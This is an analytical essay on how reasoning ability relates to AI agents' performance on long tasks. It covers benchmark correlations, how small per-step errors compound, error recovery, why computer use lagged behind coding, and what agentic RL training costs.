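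Epoch AI makes this point about its own figures. Its data on METR's time horizons run from GPT-2, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, and models so far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Model size can have a similar effect. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) argues that the dominant factor in such analyses is often just a proxy for size. The factor disappeared when Kearns used a statistical model that treats size as a cause of ability. Kearns did not cover agentic tasks, but bigger models could be better at both reasoning and acting without one ability depending on the other.

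The median correlation of 0.73 and the single factor that explains 75% of the variance are therefore weak evidence for one underlying ability. This objection applies less to PACE, because its 14 models came out within about a year of one another. Among recent, similarly trained models, scores on non-agentic questions predict agentic scores.

An overly narrow range of scores has the opposite effect and hides a real correlation. Suppose reasoning and acting correlate at 0.8 across all models, but a study includes only models whose reasoning scores have one-fifth the standard deviation of the full group. If the relationship is linear with equal scatter throughout, the correlation in the study will be only about 0.26. This is a serious problem for APTBench's negative result, since most of its models scored between 80 and 90 on MMLU and GSM8K. With a dozen models or fewer, chance could easily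 turn such a weak correlation negative.

The 30-point difference in software repair is harder to dismiss. It shows that base models with nearly the same score on a knowledge test can become very different agents. But the models may still have differed in how well they reasoned, because a test on which they all score about 87% may no longer distinguish between them.

Even a perfect correlation between reasoning and acting would not show that one causes the other. A company with more money, chips and skilled researchers can improve both by training for each separately. Its models would then lead on both kinds of test, just as they would if better reasoning were enough to improve acting. Controlled training experiments and the comparison of DeepSeek-R1 with V3 largely avoid this problem.

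Claudiness is modest evidence that a developer's choices can make a model a better or worse agent than its general level would suggest. This assumes that Claudiness is real and that Anthropic's focus on agentic work produced it. The effect was small among models whose developers had invested in both reasoning and agentic work. It could be much larger for a model whose developer invested only in reasoning, but benchmark tables contain too few such models to tell.

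## Why do agents fail long tasks whose steps they can do?

An agent that can open the right file, make a sensible edit and run the tests may still fail a job that takes a hundred such steps. One reason is that even a low error rate adds up over a long task. An agent can get further by making fewer errors or by repairing more of them. Training in reasoning clearly helps agents make fewer errors, but there is much less evidence that it helps them repair more.

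### How small error rates add up

Suppose a task has n steps, the agent gets each step right with probability p, and a single error ruins the whole task. If the errors are independent of one another, then:

P(success) = p^n

An agent that gets each step right with probability p = 0.99 completes a 100-step task 37% of the time, and one with p = 0.999 completes it 90% of the time. The longest task an agent has a 50% chance of completing is ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps, which is about 69 steps at p = 0.99 and 693 at p = 0.999. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that tests with short questions can make progress look slower than it is. A rise from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point to the score on such a test, but it makes the feasible task ten times as long.

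Now suppose the agent notices and repairs a share r of its errors before they do any damage. The failure rate per step falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − r), and the chance of success becomes:

P(success) = (1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))^n

| Errors per step | Share repaired | Success over 100 steps | Steps at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 37% | 69 |
| 1% | 80% | 82% | 346 |
| 1% | 90% | 90% | 693 |
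| 0.1% | none | 90% | 693 |

The last two agents have the same score and the same horizon. One makes ten times as many errors as the other but repairs nine out of ten of them. Better reasoning could plausibly reduce errors, while repairing them may take practice at acting. A rising score on long tasks could therefore come from either kind of improvement.

The formula ignores that repairs take time, that some errors can't be undone, and that the steps of a real task depend on one another. METR would not count 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could divide them up.

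### Does the failure rate stay constant?

If an agent's chance of failing is the same in every minute of a task, its success rate should halve each time the task grows by a fixed length, called the half-life. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, tested this on METR's data, measuring task length by the time people need to do the work. The exponential curve fitted about as well as METR's logistic curve, though he made no formal comparison.

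On this account, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. The task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be about a third of the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time, and METR had measured a quarter for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Ord took the account's fit with the data as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents were "not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes".

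People's success declined more slowly. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would have completed about 0.4% of 12-hour tasks, which are eight times as long, but they completed more than 20%. (Ord's paper prints 6.25% for 12 hours, which is the correct figure for six hours.) People may be better at correcting their own mistakes. Ord also points out that a group of people with different abilities would produce the same pattern even if each person's failure rate were constant.

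The choice of curve matters little around 50% success. *Project Euler* is a collection of mathematical puzzles that people solve by programming, and *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) found that the two kinds of curve ranked models almost identically on it and gave horizons of similar size. For high reliability the choice matters enormously. In February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord gave up the constant rate after a new analysis of METR's data had used a more flexible curve:

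P(success) = e^(−(t/s)^k)

Here t is the length of the task and s sets the scale. The failure rate is constant if k = 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is less than 1. The estimates of k were around 0.6 for most AI agents, with little change as models improved, and 0.37 for people. A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, like Claude Opus 4.6, would have a 99% horizon of about ten minutes if its failure rate were constant, but under 40 seconds if k = 0.6. Ord considers 99% horizons deeply uncertain for this reason.

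A mixture of easy and hard tasks can make an agent's failure rate per minute seem to fall with task length, even if it is constant within every task. Suppose an agent's half-life is 10 minutes on half of all tasks and 1,000 minutes on the rest. Its average success rate is 75% on 10-minute tasks, 47% on 100-minute tasks and 25% on 1,000-minute tasks. A single half-life that matched the 47% figure would give 93% on 10-minute tasks and almost zero on 1,000-minute tasks. An apparent fall in the failure rate therefore doesn't by itself show that agents that survive the start of a task have usually understood it and are less likely to fail later.

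Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that this problem is general. If a model's logistic curve puts the 80% horizon at less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, as is typical in METR's data, then the failure rate could fall, stay constant or rise over the course of each task. More data of the same kind would not show which.

Repeated attempts at the same task are more informative. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon and always failed on another third. This is very far from what a single error rate predicts. With six attempts per task, METR's current number, an agent with an even chance on every task would have mixed results on 97% of them. Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AI systems. In 83% of cases, all of a system's attempts at a task had the same result. That figure would have been about 60% if the attempts had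 been independent and METR's curve had given the right chance of success for each task.

This rules out a single error rate for all tasks, but errors could still accumulate over the steps of each task. Over 100 steps, an agent that gets 99.99% of steps right will succeed 99% of the time, and one that gets 95% right will succeed less than 1% of the time. Modest differences in how well a model handles the steps of different tasks can therefore make it succeed almost always on some tasks and almost never on others. The finding does show that bad luck explains only some failures on long tasks. In many cases the model lacks something the task requires, or takes the same wrong approach every time, so trying again won't help.

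### Do errors cause more errors?

Sinha and colleagues tested the assumption that errors are independent on a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The models answered without a chain of thought.

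All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best model compared, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. With a constant 99% accuracy per turn, reaching that point would have taken 69 turns. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on.

To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at turn 100. When the record was entirely correct, the smaller models were less accurate than at the start, so length alone lowered their accuracy somewhat. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect with a correct record. But all these models did worse as the share of errors in the record rose. Pre-training teaches models to produce likely continuations, and the most likely continuation of a text full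 of mistakes contains more mistakes.

Thinking removed the effect. Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason were equally accurate at turn 100 whatever the record contained, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Asking an ordinary model to write out its steps did not remove the effect. Telling models to check their previous answers didn't either, and the reasoning models sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

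This is good evidence that training in reasoning can supply part of what a long task requires, but the result has two possible explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to produce right answers instead of likely continuations. Or the models may have done better because the software deleted their earlier chains of thought, so they began each turn without them. The second explanation is plausible because models without reasoning training also improved when the researchers removed most of the earlier turns from the record.

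The test counts a turn as correct if the model adds the new number correctly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. A reasoning model that passes can therefore still carry an early mistake all the way to the end. In the formula, thinking keeps p from falling but does not necessarily raise r.

When Sinha and colleagues gave models many words in a single message, each standing for a number, DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than six numbers without writing out its steps, while R1 managed over 100 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. Yet METR had found R1 barely better than V3 as an agent. Part of this contrast comes from the test setups, because METR's scaffold let V3 write out a plan before each action. Still, R1's main limitation as an agent was evidently not its accuracy in carrying out a known plan.

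A similar spiral of errors happens in more realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues read records of failed runs and estimated that about 20% of the failures on GAIA, a test of web research, fit this pattern, along with 33% in a simulated shop and 48% in ALFWorld, a simulated household. These estimates depend on the researchers' judgement, and an agent may also repeat a mistake because it doesn't understand the task.

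*The Cost of Failure* (2026) addresses that objection more directly. Hard tasks cause both errors and failures, so a correlation between the two is weak evidence that errors cause failures. The researchers therefore restarted agents in ALFWorld from the same household state with the same number of actions left, but varied the record of what had happened before. The record of failed actions itself hurt the agents' performance. Their remedy is to train agents to take fewer invalid actions, which is agentic training aimed at p.

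Length can also make individual steps harder, even for a model that reasons. Zhao gave Qwen3-8B, with thinking on, chains of simple calculations in which each result feeds into the next. The short version had 24 steps, and the long version had the same 24 steps followed by 24 more. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts at the short version and 573 of 800 at the long one. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, which added only 144 tokens. A second reasoning model, gpt-oss-20b, had the same weakness on longer chains.

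When Zhao gave the second half of the chain as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate value, the error rate fell back to roughly that of a short task. Dividing up long work should therefore help, provided something can confirm that the intermediate result is right. The calculations involve no acting, so at least some of the trouble with long tasks is a weakness of reasoning itself, not of agents in particular.

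### Noticing an error and repairing it

METR's own explanation for the growth in time horizons includes both kinds of improvement. Kwa and colleagues credit greater reliability, a better ability to adapt to mistakes, logical reasoning and tool use. The part about mistakes comes from reading 31 failed attempts by a version of GPT-4 from late 2023 and 32 by o1:

| Main cause of failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
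|---|---|---|
| Repeating failed actions | 12 | 2 |
| Giving up too early | 8 | 16 |
| Wrong mental arithmetic or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
| Poor planning or choice of tool | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

The fall in repeated actions is too large to be chance, and it fits the finding that thinking protects a model from its own earlier errors. But o1 differed from GPT-4 in many ways besides its reasoning, and its failures came from harder tasks because it had solved more of the easy ones. The rise in giving up is less certain because there were so few cases. If it is real, o1 had stopped repeating useless actions but did not always find something better to do. R1 had a similar problem when it kept trying and failing to debug its own code, although METR thought it should start over.

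Li and Cai (2026) measured error repair more directly in *ReflectPO*. They had Qwen3-8B carry out long tasks with tools, using its standard reasoning, and had a stronger model mark every error and judge whether the agent later repaired it. About 84% of the trajectories contained an error. The agent repaired only 19% of its faulty steps, and it repaired every error in just 14% of the trajectories that had any. At that repair rate (r = 0.19), an error rate of 19.5% per step falls only to 15.8%.

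The same model correctly answered 87% of the questions on the mathematics test MATH-500 before any training in household chores. Strong mathematical reasoning therefore does not come with much ability to recover from errors, at least in a small model. An AI model judged the steps and may have mislabelled some, but it would have to be wrong very often to change that conclusion.

In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents recovered from an average of 71.9% of their errors in successful runs and 37.8% in unsuccessful ones. Differences in task difficulty alone could explain this gap. After recovering from one error, agents recovered from 76% of later errors of the same type, but only 47.5% of those of a different type. This suggests that recovery depends partly on fixes specific to particular types of error. However, some types may simply be easier to repair, so an agent that recovered from one such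 error would be likely to recover from another.

How well an agent handles an error depends partly on where the error comes from. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) made tools fail 20% of the time, and most models did almost as well as they did without the faults. Li and Cai cite a benchmark on which agents were worse at detecting and repairing their own errors than at recognising errors from outside. A tool that fails usually returns an error message, but an agent that has misread its instructions gets no such message and may have to suspect a mistake before it finds any evidence of one.

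Suspecting a mistake is of little use without evidence. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, reports that models do not reliably improve their answers by reviewing them without outside feedback, and can make them worse. An agent can act to get that feedback. In the discount-code example, running all the tests exposed a mistake in an edit that had looked correct. Knowing when to run such a check is a habit in how an agent acts, and verification was one of the four behaviours that Surge AI saw improve after training on office work.

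*ReflectPO* tries to train agents to recover from mistakes. The agent first makes several attempts at the same task. The software looks for points where attempts that began identically led to very different results, and for places where the agent repeated itself in a loop. A stronger model then writes a hint about what went wrong. The software restores the environment to its state after the mistake, gives the agent the hint and lets it continue. If the new attempt earns a higher reward than the original, training makes the actions in the continuation more probable. The training text omits the hint, so the model has to learn to recover without it.

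Li and Cai report that the method beat other kinds of reinforcement learning on average across two benchmarks, and that the trained agents recovered from errors on their own "to some extent". Such training needs environments whose state the software can save and restore, and trajectories that contain mistakes, but mathematics problems with a single graded answer provide neither.

The scaffold can handle part of the recovery from errors instead of the model. If it clears the record when an agent repeats a command that has just failed, it also deletes the explanation of what went wrong, as *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), a study of small models, points out. The method in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by returning the environment to an earlier state while keeping a short account of what the agent learned from the abandoned attempt. *AgentRewind*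 (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves matching copies of the record and the environment so that an agent can go back. Both methods raised success with several models, without retraining them.

An agent with either tool still has to recognise that it has gone wrong, and neither tool can undo a sent email or a payment. Both tools work best for software in a sealed test environment. *The Horizon Gap* argues that success on long tasks depends increasingly on the scaffold and less on the model. This is hard to accept as a general rule, because METR found that o3 had almost the same horizon in two scaffolds. A scaffold seems to help most where the model lacks a habit it could have learned in training.

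### Keeping track of a long job

An agent on a long job also has to decide what to remember, since the full record may not fit in its prompt. A bad summary can lead it to repeat an old error. Suppose the agent in the discount-code example restores the step that converts codes to lowercase, and the scaffold then summarizes the record. If the summary leaves out why the agent restored the step, the agent may delete it again.

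In *CompactionRL* (2026), the researchers kept the same model as the agent but had different models write its summaries, and found that the agent's success depended on how good the summaries were. They then trained an agent to write its own. The training made a summary more probable when the agent went on to complete the task and less probable when it failed, without scoring the summary separately.

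*AutoCompact* (2026) also trains a coding agent to choose when to summarise. The only reward is whether the final code passes its tests, and that reward is used to train the edits, the decision to summarise and the summary itself. In *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (2025), the agent opens a separate branch for a subtask and keeps only the essential results when it returns. After reinforcement learning, agents using this method matched or beat agents with room for much longer records.

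Picking out the important facts in a long text mostly requires understanding it, so a better reasoner should write better summaries without special training. But it can't easily know which details it will need fifty steps later, and practice on whole tasks teaches this. Nobody has yet compared the two contributions by giving equally strong reasoners the same scaffold, one with this practice and one without. Some memory management may not need training. *ReFold* (2026) compresses old observations and finished steps so that the agent can restore them, and it leaves the model unchanged.

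### Are newer agents more reliable?

If better reasoning reduced errors and improved recovery together, newer models should be much more consistent as well as more successful. Rabanser and colleagues tested this with 15 models from early 2024 to mid-2026. Each model attempted every task five times, on GAIA and on 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They measured consistency like this, averaged over all the tasks:

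consistency = (2 × success rate − 1)²

An agent that gets the same result every time has a consistency of 1. An agent that succeeds in four of five attempts has a consistency of 0.36, and one that succeeds in three of five has 0.04.

Consistency was low even for the newest models. Accuracy rose considerably, but a broader score than consistency alone, which also covered changes in wording and how well a model could judge its own results, improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than others, but their lead in accuracy was larger. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, and many were sensitive to harmless rewording of the instructions.

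A model's consistency score can fall as the model improves. An agent that always fails a task has perfect consistency, and if it learns to succeed half the time, its consistency drops to zero. This may be one reason small models were often as consistent as large ones. The comparison may also understate the benefit of reasoning, because the researchers switched off deliberate randomness in the ordinary models, but the reasoning models did not offer that setting.

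In a test directly relevant to error recovery, the researchers asked the agent after each task how confident it was that it had succeeded. Recent models' average confidence matched their actual success rate better than earlier models' did. But on GAIA, recent models were not noticeably better at telling their successful attempts from their failed ones, and some of the newest were worse. On the more structured tasks of τ-bench, they had generally improved at this.

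## Why did computer use lag behind mathematics and coding?

Computer use, which means operating ordinary software through screenshots, mouse and keyboard, is the clearest example of an ability that did not come with better reasoning. In the summer of 2025, the best models could do programming tasks that take people an hour or two, but no model working alone could complete half of a set of desktop chores that take people about two minutes each. A year later, the best model completed 86% of such chores, compared with 72% for people. Training specifically for computer use seems to account for most of the improvement, though it worked best in models that already reasoned well. In mid-2026, agents still failed most office jobs that take an hour or more, mainly for reasons that have little to do with operating a screen.

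### What a screen demands

A programming agent that runs a command gets back text and an exit code that shows whether the command succeeded, but an agent that clicks a button gets only another screenshot. If the new screenshot looks the same as the old one, the click may have missed or the page may still be loading, and the agent has to work out which. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) describes the screen as richer feedback and command output as cleaner.

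Clicking is itself hard for a language model, which has to express a place in a picture as a pair of numbers. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model*, from October 2024, explains that Claude counts how many pixels it must move the cursor, and calls training it to do this accurately "critical". The picture may also be less sharp than the real screen, because the service shrinks images that are too large. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* gives the limits for the Claude 4.6 models as 1,568 pixels on the longer side and 1.15 million pixels in total. On a screen of 2,560 by 1,440 pixels, a 16-pixel icon therefore shrinks to about 9 pixels. A button 2,000 pixels from the left edge appears at about 1,117, and if the scaffold doesn't convert the number back, the click lands in the wrong place.

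Claude saw the screen as a series of screenshots, which Anthropic compares to a flipbook, so it could miss a notification that appeared and disappeared between two of them. Some of what an agent needs to know also isn't on the screen, such as a filter it set three pages ago or an email that arrived after it last checked the inbox.

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) suggests how much a model's performance can drop when it works through a screen. OpenAI built Operator on GPT-4o and trained it to use a computer as a person does, but on several tasks it did far worse than GPT-4o did with text. GPT-4o created a Bitcoin wallet in 86% of attempts, compared with 10% for Operator. GPT-4o found an access key among the computer's files in 32% of attempts, and Operator never did. In another test, Operator reached the right page of a genetic database in all ten attempts but never correctly reported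 the first 60 letters of the DNA sequence.

Operator had trouble reading long random strings. It could often have copied and pasted them, but it almost always read them from the screenshot instead. Its mistakes therefore came from poor choices of action as well as poor vision.

### How far behind was it?

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* used published benchmark scores to estimate time horizons in other fields. The best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in science questions, mathematics contests and software. Horizons in visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, so a model with a 100-minute horizon in software might have a horizon of only a minute or two in computer use.

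The horizons were growing at similar rates, however, and METR put computer use about two years behind. If horizons double every four months, two years is six doublings, or a factor of 64, so the two estimates agree.

These figures are rough. For OSWorld, the main test of desktop computer use, METR had only each model's overall score, so it couldn't measure how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. It assumed the same rate of decline as for its own software tasks. It estimated how long tasks take people from the lengths of demonstrations, adjusted for people's failures. The figures could easily be off by a factor of two or three in either direction, but that would not close a 40-fold gap.

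### From 15% to 86%

OSWorld tests agents on Linux desktop tasks, such as duplicating the last two slides of a presentation. People completed 72.4% of the tasks in the original tests. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) introduced the model behind Operator, and that model raised the best score from 22.0% to 38.1%. The scores below come from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which copies the official results for a revised version of the test. They are all for models working without a second model or a special scaffold.

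| Date | Model | Version of OSWorld | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | original | 14.9% |
| January 2025 | OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent | original | 38.1% |
| July 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Verified | 43.9% |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Verified | 62.9% |
| March 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Verified | 72.1% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Verified | 86.0% |

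OpenAI's models passed the human score in a single jump. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports 75.0% for that model and 47.3% for GPT-5.2.

Epoch AI's *OSWorld* points out that the benchmark's July 2025 revision changed most of the tasks, so the human score, which dates from the original tasks, may no longer apply. An agent can complete about 15% of the tasks using only the terminal, and another 30% largely with Python scripts. Some of the rise in scores may therefore come from better programming rather than better use of a screen.

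XLANG Lab, which created OSWorld, responded to the high scores with a much harder test, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026). It has 108 tasks, and the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expense claim on an old web portal. It has to follow a PDF guide, match receipts in an inbox with bank charges, find an employee's details in an earlier report, and revise the claim when a new email arrives. It should also notice conflicting evidence and ask the user about it.

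Each task has about 27 checkpoints. In June 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, met every checkpoint on only 20.6% of tasks, although its average score with partial credit was 54.8%. The same model had scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified.

*OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) describes computer use as a hallmark feature of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, compared with 70.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 65.7% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra took about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol took 75. But the 72.6% includes partial credit and covers only the tasks that work offline, so it doesn't show how many tasks Astra finished and can't be compared with the 20.6%.

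*Agent World Model in the Wild* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) offers a fairer comparison because it tests several models on OSWorld 2.0 in the same scaffold. Average scores with partial credit were 47.1% for GPT-5.5, 48.3% for Opus 4.8, 52.8% for Opus 5 and 60.8% for Astra. These results show progress on long tasks, but slower progress than the headline numbers do.

### Was weak vision the problem?

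In the July 2025 results on OSWorld-Verified, OpenAI's o3, among the strongest reasoners of its time, completed 23.0% of the tasks. A version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained for computer use completed 30.5%, though GPT-4o was a much weaker reasoner. A third system, which combined o3 with a small 7-billion-parameter model called Jedi that specialises in finding the right spot on the screen, completed 51.0%.

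So o3 could often work out the next step but could not point to the right place on the screen. Adding a small model to do the pointing more than doubled its score. Pointing was not enough either, since UI-TARS-1.5, a specialised model about the size of Jedi, scored 27.4% by itself. Better reasoning helped once the pointing was in place. GTA1, which also adds a pointing model, scored 53.1% with o3 and 63.4% a few months later with GPT-5. GPT-5 also had more agentic training, so better reasoning may not explain the whole gain.

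When OpenAI (2025) replaced the GPT-4o-based model in its Operator product with one based on o3, it gave the new model additional fine-tuning rather than relying on o3's reasoning alone.

Weak vision can't be the whole explanation, because in METR's comparison agents lagged about as badly on WebArena, a web-browsing test where they could read each page's structure as text. Even an agent that reads the page perfectly has to know how online shops, forms and menus usually behave.

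### Was there too little to learn from?

The internet is full of worked mathematics and finished code, but it contains few records of computer use that match each screen to the action that followed, so developers had to make their own. To train Operator, OpenAI used demonstrations by human trainers, among other data. It first used supervised learning to teach Operator to read screens and click accurately, then reinforcement learning to teach it to reason, correct errors and adapt to surprises.

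It is less clear how much such data a model needs. Anthropic trained Claude on only a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, and was surprised by how quickly the skill spread to other software. That would make sense if computer use were a general ability that a model needs to learn only once. But Claude still failed 85% of OSWorld tasks at that point. OpenAI found that its agent made many inefficient attempts in interfaces it had rarely encountered in training. The agent created a shopping list in a to-do app in all ten attempts, but completed a formatting task in an unfamiliar web editor in only four of ten. It was also generally imprecise at editing text, so unfamiliarity may not explain the whole difference.

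Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, thinks another cause has received too little attention. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, a June 2026 essay from the Dwarkesh Podcast, he begins by asking why computer use had progressed more slowly than mathematics and coding. Reinforcement learning works well where a program can check the result, and computer use seems easy to check. A program could confirm, for example, that a shop received an order.

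Patel's answer is that a task must also be "grindable", meaning that many copies of an agent can attempt it in parallel in a simulator that always restarts from the same state. Models need so many copies because they learn very little from each attempt. A developer can give a thousand programming agents identical copies of a repository, but can't send a thousand agents through Amazon's checkout, because Amazon would detect and block them. Developers can build copies of Gmail or Slack instead, but Patel considers this slow and laborious.

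Reinforcement learning that scores each attempt relative to its group works only if all the attempts start from the same state. If sixteen agents try to buy the last pair of shoes in a real shop, the first success makes the task impossible for the other fifteen, so their failures don't measure how good their choices were.

Patel also accepts that models get too little good visual data and that video fills their working memory quickly, at around a million tokens an hour. His argument better explains a late start than slow progress, because METR had found that computer use was improving about as fast as other fields. OSWorld runs on desktops that researchers can reset, so some replayable practice was available early on, and developers lacked variety more than simulators.

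### Building computers to practise on

Patel expected computer use to improve quickly once AI could build the copied applications itself. That autumn, Wang and colleagues at Microsoft Research and several universities published a system in which AI models do much of this work.

A coding agent invents a person with a job, contacts and ongoing projects, then plans that person's life one day at a time. For each day, it writes a program that fills in the person's messages, files and accounts. The researchers keep the result only if two runs of the program produce the same state, which is the replayability that Patel asks for. By the last day, a typical computer holds about 50 local files and 170,000 database records. It also has access to copies of real websites, 15 of which the team took from another project.

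The agent then writes tasks that require the screen, the command line and direct connections to services. In one, a technician needs a surge protector for a sports bar's display wall. Completing the task means confirming the order in a chat, ranking the candidates from three files, and putting the best one in a shopping cart. Two products have identical specifications, and only their photographs show which one is white with a digital display.

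The researchers have six agents attempt each task before accepting it. At least one must succeed, and a program, a language model and another agent that inspects the computer must agree on every result. The tasks are hard even for the best models. GPT-6 Astra solves about 60% in one attempt and still fails more than a quarter when given eight.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model with 35 billion weights, on about 300 of the 341 tasks. It first imitated 100 trajectories by a stronger model, GLM-5.2, and then practised by reinforcement learning. Its scores rose on all eight outside benchmarks:

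| Test | Before | After | Without imitating GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | 33.2% | 49.2% | 42.8% |
| OSWorld 2.0, partial credit | 13.2% | 21.7% | 13.5% |
| WebArena | 53.5% | 67.3% | 58.0% |
| Average of all eight tests | 42.8% | 53.4% | 48.1% |

This supports Patel, because practice on artificial computers helped with software the model had not trained on. It also supports the idea of a general skill, though the agent could use commands as well as the screen, so the gains don't all come from better clicking. Without the imitation stage, the average gain fell by about half, and nearly all of the gain on the longest tasks disappeared. Some of what the model learned therefore came from another developer's earlier work.

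A more heavily specialised model did much better on short tasks. Holo3, which also has 35 billion weights, completed 80.4% of OSWorld-Verified in April 2026. Kimi K2.6, a much larger general model, scored 73.1%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1%. Holo3 probably doesn't reason as well as either. A developer can evidently achieve a high score at computer use without first building a leading reasoner, though a specialist may do less well on long tasks or in software unlike OSWorld's.

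### Mathematics inside a web page

Amazon's *Portable Reasoning* seems to support the opposite conclusion. It describes a model that solved mathematics problems well as plain text. The researchers then put the same problems on web pages, where the model had to read the question, click on a box and type the answer. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school problems, fell sharply. The model often described the box and wrote that it would type an answer, but did not work the problem out.

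The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning on a few thousand mathematics problems. After about one pass through the problems, the gap between its performance on text and on screen shrank sharply. The model also got better at answering questions about history, law and medicine on web pages, although the reinforcement learning used only mathematics problems.

Amazon's model did its mathematics inside web pages, so it was trained in reasoning and acting at once. Every attempt included reading the page, clicking and typing, and the model was rewarded only if the answer arrived in the box. The questions on other subjects came in the same kind of page. The experiment therefore can't show whether training in mathematics alone teaches a model to use a screen. If it does, computer use looks much less like a separate ability. To find out, Amazon would have had to train a second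 copy on the same problems as plain text and then test it on the pages. The nearest existing result is discouraging, because Microsoft's rStar2-Agent learned mathematics with a Python tool and got no better at using other tools.

The experiment suggests that the ability was partly latent. The model already knew the mathematics and needed fairly little practice to use it on a page. Amazon thinks earlier fine-tuning, which rewarded short and efficient actions, had suppressed the model's reasoning. If so, training the model to act had created part of the gap. Answering one question in one box is a very small task, though, so the result doesn't show that equally little practice would prepare the model for an hour of office work.

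Amazon later added a stage of reasoning training before its training on full web tasks, using harder mathematics, programming, charts and tables but avoiding complicated interfaces. Agents given this training dealt with pop-ups and checked the page before answering, while agents trained directly on web tasks sometimes scrolled aimlessly or stopped too soon. Amazon gives examples but no scores, so the size of the benefit is unknown. If the benefit holds up, reasoning training makes later computer-use training more productive but doesn't replace it. That weakens the case for treating the two as fully separate, because a funder who paid only for reasoning would still make it easier for someone else to build a capable computer-use agent.

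### Has the lag closed?

Computer use has caught up with software on chores of a few minutes, but it was still far behind on longer jobs in mid-2026. XLANG Lab found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed only 20–24% of the computer-use tasks that take people less than 45 minutes, and none of those that take more than 163 minutes. Their 50% horizon, the length of task they complete half the time, was therefore well under 45 minutes on this test. METR had estimated the software horizon of the slightly older Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, at least 16 times as long. The comparison puts computer use at a disadvantage, because missing one checkpoint out of 27 counts as a failure. Still, the gap in horizons could be nearly as wide as in 2025, with both fields having improved at a similar rate.

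The failures have changed, however. Agents in *OSWorld 2.0* mostly clicked where they meant to, but they lost track of constraints, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked, and didn't check their work. Every model spent less than 7% of its effort on recovering from errors and repairing them. Longer thinking raised partial scores more than it raised the number of finished tasks. Apart from a few tasks where the screen keeps changing, these are the weaknesses agents show on long jobs in general. Many agents also now avoid the screen when they can. GPT-5.5, for example, spent 78% of its effort on code, files and direct connections to services.

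Dedicated training is the best explanation for the part of the gap that has closed. Both Anthropic and OpenAI had to teach their first computer-use models to locate and click on things, and a small pointing model helped o3 more than its own reasoning could. Models were still getting better at finding controls in late 2026. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can locate a given control in professional software, GPT-6 Astra scored 92.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol 76.9%. OpenAI attributes Astra's performance on office work to "targeted training for professional environments" as well as to better computer use, but it has not published a comparison showing how much each contributed.

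## What does training for autonomy cost, and can it be funded separately?

Agentic training takes place in RL environments, and a developer pays for both the tasks and the computing power to train the model on them. A small but useful amount of this training costs roughly $1 million to $2 million at early-2026 prices. The largest developers spend far more on environments, though still only a small fraction of what they spend on computing. A funder who wants better reasoning can decline to pay for agentic training, but stopping other people from adding it later is much harder, especially once the model's weights are public.

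### How an RL environment works

Around the start of 2026, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at startups and AI labs for Epoch AI's newsletter. They describe an environment as the actions a model can take and everything that determines what those actions do, such as files, a database or a copy of a website. A task adds a prompt, which sets the goal, and a grader, which scores the result. The grader is usually a program or another language model with a list of criteria.

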